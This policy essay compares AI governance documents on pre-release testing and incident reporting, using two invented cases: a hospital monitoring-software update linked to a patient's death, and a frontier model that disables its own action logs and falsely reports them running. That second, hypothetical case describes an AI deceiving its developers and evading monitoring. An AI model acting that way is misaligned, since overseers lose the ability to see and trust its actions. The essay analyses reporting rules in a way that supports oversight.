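A veterans' hospital belongs to a federal agency, so the memo would apply to its X-ray software. The agency would have to test the software under realistic conditions before using it. If the developer refused to reveal how the software works, the agency would still have to test it by other means, such as feeding it scans and checking the answers. It would also have to monitor the software once it was in use, train the staff and give people affected by its decisions a way to appeal. A private hospital could install the same software without doing any of this, although US rules on medical devices might still apply to the developer.

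Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the practices in place for high-impact AI, and were to stop using systems that did not comply. The Blueprint set no such consequence, but the agencies largely enforce this one on themselves.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices for a particular system by explaining in writing why following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The first ground could apply in an epidemic, when waiting for a full test of a diagnostic tool might lead to more deaths than using it. The second is easier to apply too broadly, because almost any delay is an obstacle to someone's operations. The officer must report each waiver to the budget office within 30 days and review it every year. Small, temporary pilot projects can also be exempt if the officer keeps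 track of them, even though a new system's faults are most likely to appear during a trial.

Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver with its justification, or state that they have none. Most must also publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies don't have to list individual uses. A journalist can therefore find out that a veterans' hospital uses AI software to read X-rays and whether the agency has excused that software from testing. The memo does not require agencies to publish test results, so the journalist may not learn how many tumours the software missed.

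The memo imposes no general duty to report AI incidents either. If monitoring shows that the X-ray software performs poorly on older scanners, the agency must deal with the problem or stop using the software, but it doesn't have to warn other hospitals. Patients can appeal against a decision once they know about it, but a patient whose tumour was missed has received an apparently clear result and has no reason to appeal.

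## How the documents compare when an AI system fails

Putting the same two invented failures to every document makes the differences between them easier to see.

A hospital uses AI software that monitors patients' heart rate, blood pressure and blood test results and alerts nurses when a patient is getting worse. The supplier installs an update on a Monday, and the software stops flagging some patients who are getting worse. One of them dies on Thursday.

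*The deception.* A frontier developer has released a model that its own engineers also use to maintain their servers. The model switches off some of the logs that record its actions and falsely reports that all the logs are running. The engineers find out three weeks later. Nobody has been harmed, but the developer accepts that the model's ability to hide its actions has made a catastrophe more likely.

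The answers depend on place, date and type of system, so the comparison needs some assumptions:

- Both failures happen in autumn 2028, and no law changes before then. The EU's postponed duties and New York's law will both apply by that date.
- The hospital and the developer are within reach of whichever document is under discussion. For the US federal memo, for example, the hospital belongs to the veterans' service.
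- The supplier first sold the hospital software after the EU's rules began. The software counts as high-risk and doesn't run on a frontier model.
- The frontier developer is large enough to meet every legal threshold.

### The death on the ward

Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier must have tested the software before release against thresholds it set itself. Whether the update needed a new formal assessment depends on how much it changed the system. Most of the documents call for tests before release but seldom mention updates, which is a weakness. An exception is the 2024 safety pledge, in which 17 Chinese companies promised tests before every release or update.

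The death is a "serious incident" if the software led to it, even indirectly. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes a very similar example, in which a system wrongly classes a patient as low risk and a doctor misses a condition that would otherwise have been easy to spot. On the draft's reading of the law, the next steps would be:

1. The hospital informs the supplier within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the supplier doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the hospital takes over the supplier's duties.
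2. The supplier reports to the national regulator as soon as it suspects that the software caused the death. The limit is ten days after the supplier or the hospital became aware of it.
3. The supplier tells the regulator before it changes anything that could hide the cause. The draft mentions software updates and edits to log files.

The third step is awkward because the supplier will want to undo the update at once to protect patients in other hospitals. It can do this lawfully if it informs the regulator first, and in the meantime it can tell hospitals to stop relying on the alerts.

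The supplier may also dispute the cause by arguing that an alert would have made no difference, since some patients who are getting worse die despite prompt care. Under the draft, the fault caused the death only if the patient would have lived without it, or probably would have. But the duty to report a death begins with a suspicion, so a supplier that waits for certainty is taking a legal risk.

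European regulators would probably class this software as a medical device. The supplier would then have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act, which the European Commission interprets as significant interference with rights on a large scale. One death after a faulty update would not qualify. The older law on medical devices would require a report of the death, also within ten days, and a manufacturer that corrects a device already in use must issue a safety notice that the public can read. The public might therefore learn more under the device law than under the AI Act. The comparison below assumes instead that the software falls outside the device law, perhaps as a tool for sorting emergency patients, which the AI Act lists as a sensitive use.

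If the patient died in December 2026 instead, the AI Act would probably require no report at all, but the device law already would.

California's SB 53 probably wouldn't require anyone to report the death. The supplier isn't a frontier developer, and one death is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. A single death can be reportable if it results from tampering with a frontier model's weights or from a developer losing control of a model, but a faulty update to hospital software involves neither.

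The state might still learn of the death through older channels. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that US hospitals must report severe incidents to state agencies and device manufacturers must report malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration. But these channels were not designed for AI, and a report that "the alarm failed" may not mention an AI model or an update.

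### The deception that harmed nobody

California's law fits the second failure much better, because the failure meets all four conditions the law requires: the model deceived its developer, did so to undermine monitoring, was not in a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The developer has 15 days from discovery to report to the Office of Emergency Services. New York allows 72 hours.

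The last condition is the easiest to dispute. In the example, the developer is assumed to accept the higher risk, but a real developer might decide that the model had only mishandled the logs, and no outsider would be there to disagree.

The engineers would not have to report the same behaviour if they had found it in a red-teaming exercise designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible because developers would otherwise have a reason to avoid such exercises, but it means the state may not learn the results of the tests most likely to reveal the problem.

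SB 53 also doesn't clearly require the developer to have tested for deception. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, developers must explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks. A company could write that it has no good test for deception yet and still release the model.

In the EU, the deception is not a serious incident, because nobody died and nothing broke. The stricter rules for the most capable general-purpose models don't change this. A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice would have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, but switching off a few logs may not amount to one. The company might still have to revise the model's safety report, which it files with the AI Office, because the discovery undermines the case that the model is safe. The regulator would then at least learn what happened, though not through an incident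 report.

The EU's high-risk rules therefore require a report of the death but not of the deception, while California's law requires a report of the deception and probably not of the death. The EU's rules cover the death because the EU built them on product safety law, where an injury is the usual reason to investigate. California's law covers the deception because its legislators were worried about catastrophes, and a reporting duty that starts only after a catastrophe is of little use.

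If a nurse had noticed the patient on Thursday and saved her, neither the AI Act nor SB 53 would require the supplier to report the fault, even though the fault is the same and other hospitals may have the same update.

### The answers side by side

The table applies the five questions to each document. "Nothing" in the last column means no formal consequence.

| Document | Who tests, and when? | Against what measure, and does an outsider check? | Is the death or the deception reportable? | Who hears, and by when? | What if nobody complies? |
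|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles | Nobody named | "Verifiably" safe where feasible; no check | Neither, though the cause of the death should be traceable | Nobody | Nothing |
| Montréal Declaration | Nobody named; before release | "Strict" reliability; authorities can see the tests | Both | Authorities, stakeholders, people affected and sometimes the public; no deadline | Nothing |
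| Google's current principles | Google; no set time | "Rigorous" testing; no check | Neither | Nobody | Nothing |
| OECD principles and company guidance | Developers and users, throughout a system's life | No "unreasonable" risk; outside tests suggested | The death; the deception is unclear | Governments, affected groups, the public and others; no deadline | Complaint to a National Contact Point |
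| UNESCO Recommendation | Developers and users; before release, if human rights are at risk | "Broadly tested"; external review | Neither, though states should investigate the death | Nobody | Nothing |
| EU ethics guidelines | Developers; no set time | Red teams suggested; audit possible | Both, for the organisation's own records | Nobody named | Nothing |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider; before release | Provider's own thresholds; outside check for some products | The death | National regulator, in ten days; not the public | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
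| EU AI Act and Code, most capable models | Provider; before and after release | Up-to-date methods; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Neither | AI Office, in two to 15 days, if a model leads to harm; not the public | Fines of up to 3% of turnover; withdrawal |
| G7 Hiroshima code | Developers; mainly before release | No pass mark; outside tests included | Both, loosely | Governments, developers, the public and others; no deadline | Nothing |
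| White House and Seoul pledges | Companies; before release | Own thresholds; some outside testing | Neither | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris Call | Developers; "where appropriate" | Independent testers "where appropriate" | The deception, loosely | Other signatories; no deadline | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers describe what they do | Own thresholds; outside check optional | The deception | Emergency office, in 15 days; not the public | Up to $1 million per violation |
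| New York's RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The deception | State finance department, in 72 hours; not the public | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| China's binding rules | Providers of public generative AI; before launch | Fixed pass marks; regulator can retest | Probably neither | Regulators or police, in one to four hours, for large network incidents | No launch; fines |
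| China's safety framework | Developers; regularly | Own objectives; no check | The death; the deception arguably | Authorities, "promptly" | Nothing |
| Australia's 2025 guidance | Developers and users; before use | Own criteria; reviewer may be internal | The death; the deception as "good practice" | Regulators "and/or the public", in a "reasonable timeframe" | Nothing |
| Singapore's 2024 framework | Developers; no set time | Common benchmarks and outside testers, in future | Depends on severity, which it leaves undefined | Perhaps the government and public; no deadline | Nothing |
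| US federal memo | Agencies; before use | Realistic conditions; reviewer inside the agency | Neither | Nobody outside the agency | The agency must stop using the system |

Fifteen of the 18 rows call for some form of testing. Only five set a reporting deadline in hours or days. Of those five, one covers the death, two cover the deception, and none covers both. The Montréal Declaration clearly covers both, but it has no deadline and nobody enforces it.

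Testing also has more technical detail behind it than incident reporting. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists international standards for measuring classification accuracy and neural network robustness. Agarwal and Nene write that incident reporting has no legal mandate, standard categories or systematic procedures in most countries. The binding laws are a partial exception. The EU requires "appropriate" accuracy but sets a ten-day deadline for reports, probably because a deadline is easier to write than a measure of accuracy that suits every product.

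Nearly every document that specifies who should receive incident information includes an authority. Five also include the public, but all five are voluntary. None of the binding laws gives the public the incident report itself. The dead patient's family would therefore have the best claim to information under the Montréal Declaration, which is unenforceable. They would have no claim to the supplier's report under the AI Act, even though that law is backed by fines.

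The documents handle near misses worst. Only California and New York require anyone to report the deception, and neither state would require a report about the patient the nurse saved.

### One event under several definitions

Some of these differences come from policy and some from how the documents use terms. Sidhu and colleagues compared the main definitions of "incident" and found that only some require an event to cause harm. The laws they examined define only narrower terms such as "serious incident", not "incident" itself.

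The databases also differ. The AI Incident Database could record the deception as a "near harm" event, and the OECD's monitor would class it as a hazard. The AIAAIC Repository also accepts potential harm, but its definition requires that the event "becomes public", so the repository would list the deception only if someone leaked it or the developer announced it. A researcher counting cases of deceptive AI could get a different total from each source.

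Report forms raise similar problems. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's form asks for an incident's end date without defining it. For the hospital, that could be Thursday, when the patient died, or the day the supplier repaired the software. The Commission's form also focuses on harm to users, but the users here are the nurses, not the patient who died. The OECD's form covers a wider range of people.

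Gaps in a definition can affect what companies report. Wei and Heim describe research by Kesari (2023) on US state laws that require companies to report data breaches. Some states exempted encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thief had also stolen the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. California's gap over stolen model weights is similar.

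Using a single definition of an incident for every purpose would probably be a mistake, even though it would make counting easier, because a regulator with ten staff needs a higher threshold than a database that researchers use to look for patterns. It would be enough for each law and database to state which kinds of harm and near miss it includes, in terms that others can map onto their own.

### What gives each document force

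Mittelstadt's complaint that AI principles lacked the accountability found in medicine still applies to about half of the documents in the table. The others rely on one or more of the following, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. *Reputation.* A company that breaks the Hiroshima code or its White House pledge risks bad publicity. This requires somebody to find out, and in both invented failures the company could keep quiet.
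2. *Complaint bodies.* The patient's family could take the supplier to an OECD National Contact Point. Its main sanction is a critical statement.
3. *Consumer-deception law.* A regulator can act against a company whose public claims about testing are false. This works only for certain kinds of claim.
4. *Purchasing rules and contracts.* A US federal agency must stop using a high-impact system that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless it grants a waiver. Any hospital can write tests and reporting deadlines into its contract and go to court over them.
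5. *Fines.* The EU, California and New York can all fine companies for breaking at least some of the duties above.
6. *Exclusion from the market.* A Chinese chatbot that fails its security assessment can't lawfully open to the public, and the European Commission can have a general-purpose model withdrawn.

The order is only rough because the size of the penalty also matters. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is trivial to a company with billions in revenue, and losing a contract with a large group of hospitals could cost a supplier more. The likelihood of enforcement matters too, since a modest fine that a regulator regularly imposes may influence a company more than a much larger one that nobody has ever paid.

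*When a broken promise deceives consumers.* In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission treats a claim or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they choose. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It has used this power for years against companies that broke their own privacy policies. For a first offence it usually obtains an order, and large penalties follow if the company breaks it, as Facebook did before it paid $5 billion in 2019.

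Most AI principles, such as "We pursue rigorous testing", are so vague that they are hard to prove false. If the hospital supplier's website had said "we test every update on records from three hospitals before release", and the supplier had skipped the test that week, the claim would have been specific, false and important to a buyer. A hospital is not a typical consumer, so it would more likely sue for breach of contract or misrepresentation, but the same reasoning applies to a health app sold to patients.

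The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices deals with codes of conduct directly. Breaking one can count as misleading consumers if three conditions hold:

- the commitment is firm and someone can verify it, so a mere aspiration doesn't count;
- the company says in its marketing that the code binds it;
- the breach is likely to change the average consumer's decision.

The Hiroshima code uses phrases such as "work towards" and "where appropriate" throughout, and these would usually fail the first condition. Such wording makes a code easy to sign and also protects companies that ignore it.

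In the deception case, a company's statement can become false after it is published. If the developer's website tells subscribers that it logs everything the model does, that claim was wrong for three weeks without the developer knowing. Leaving the claim up after discovering the error is much harder to defend. SB 53 makes enforcement easier in California. As the AI Safety Newsletter summarises it, frontier developers must not lie about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage them, and the Attorney General doesn't need to find a misled customer.

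### Whether rules leave traces in recorded failures

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for signs of monitoring, reporting and repair in real AI failures. They started with 1,365 records in the AI Incident Database, kept incidents from 2020 to 2026, and removed misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other cases with little bearing on the rules, which left 480.

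Software searched the reports on each incident for keywords linked to provisions of the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and a voluntary US framework for managing AI risk. For example, words about recalls, suspensions or shutdowns counted as evidence that somebody had withdrawn the system. The main results were:

- 77.1% of the incidents had no evidence of the monitoring after sale that the AI Act requires.
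- Among incidents to which the Act's reporting article seemed relevant, 82.9% had no evidence of a report.
- In 57.5%, somebody recalled, suspended or removed the system, mostly after harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure.
- The organisation's own monitoring detected only 24 incidents, or 5%. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases brought the others to light.

Mumtaz and colleagues describe the first two figures as non-compliance. This is misleading because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply to these incidents, and many presumably happened outside the EU.

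The method also can't distinguish a company that did nothing from one that acted privately. This problem will remain after the rules take effect, because authorities do not publish reports made under Article 73. Even if the hospital supplier reported the death as required, a keyword search of the news would not find the report.

In the study's most striking result, 87.5% of the incidents that organisations found themselves counted as at least partly compliant with the monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues warn that the first group is small and that organisations with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that the coding used the method of detection as evidence of monitoring, so an incident that a company detected itself was likely to count as monitored almost by definition. The comparison therefore provides little evidence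 about whether monitoring improves anything else.

Someone who follows the news can seldom tell whether a company was monitoring its system or whether it reported the failure. Most failures that become public do so because of outsiders, but this finding is partly a result of the source, since the database omits faults that companies find and fix quietly.

### The case for reporting near misses

Other industries have dealt with incident reporting for decades. Wei and Heim reviewed the practice in nine of them in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care.

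The main argument for reporting near misses is that they are so common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harmful events. On the hospital ward, nurses may well have caught several patients the alerts missed between Monday and Thursday. If one of them had reported a near miss on Tuesday, the hospital could have stopped relying on the alerts, and the patient who died on Thursday might have lived. The argument is stronger for the deceptive model, because the harmful event that would trigger a report is too serious to wait for.

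The same numbers also support the main objection, which is overload. Regulators can't read 300 reports for every injury, and Sidhu and colleagues note that the burden grows if people have to review each one by hand. Safety reports can also get lost among product complaints. But aviation shows that a large volume is manageable. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others, had received more than two million by 2023, or about 40,000 a year since it opened in 1975.

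The argument that incident reports would overload the state is also much stronger for hospitals than for frontier developers. Thousands of hospitals could each report dozens of missed alerts a month, but only a few companies train frontier models. If those companies reported more cases of deception than the state could read, the number of reports would itself be important information.

People are less likely to report mistakes when they expect to be punished. In a survey of health workers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file a report if lawyers could not obtain it for a court case. Companies may respond to the same fear by keeping fewer records, which would leave investigators worse off.

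In aviation, safety reports go to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and with some exceptions the aviation regulator can't use a report to punish the person who filed it. Such protection may deprive victims of evidence. That loss is serious when a patient has died, but small when nobody was hurt, because there is nobody to compensate. It therefore makes sense to protect reports of near misses but not reports of deaths.

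This is also a reason to keep the two kinds of report apart. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems both help an industry learn from its mistakes and hold companies responsible for them, because the first goal requires trust and the second requires penalties. California partly combines the two. A report of the deception goes to an emergency office, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), that office or the Attorney General may share it with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The Attorney General can also seek penalties, so a cautious company lawyer will probably read "materially increased" risk as narrowly as possible.

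A precise account of how the model switched off its logs could help an attacker, which justifies withholding technical details from the public until there is a fix. It could also embarrass the developer in front of customers and investors, but that justifies very little secrecy. Neither risk is a reason to keep the details from other developers, whose models may be able to do the same thing, yet California's list of recipients doesn't include those developers. The state could send them a version without the company's name, much as NASA does for airlines.

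Copying aviation's voluntary system in full would probably not work. US railways tried a version that was also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be keener, since they compete fiercely and already hesitate to share information about their models. The AI industry also has almost no trade unions, which help to run some of aviation's other reporting programmes.

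Compulsory reporting has worked better than its critics sometimes suggest. Kesari found that when US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. But this evidence concerns harmful events, and a duty to report near misses is harder to enforce because there is no victim to reveal that a company stayed silent.

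The two invented failures probably call for different arrangements. For frontier developers, a narrow compulsory duty like California's seems right, because there are few of them and they have too little goodwill toward one another for a voluntary scheme. The duty would work better with a clearer criterion than "materially increased" risk, such as requiring a report whenever a model disables or falsifies its own monitoring outside testing. For hospitals, a voluntary and protected channel would be more practical, if its operator can warn every other hospital that uses the same software. A nurse who has just saved a patient has little time for forms, so the report should take only a few minutes and should not require her to know that an AI system was the cause.
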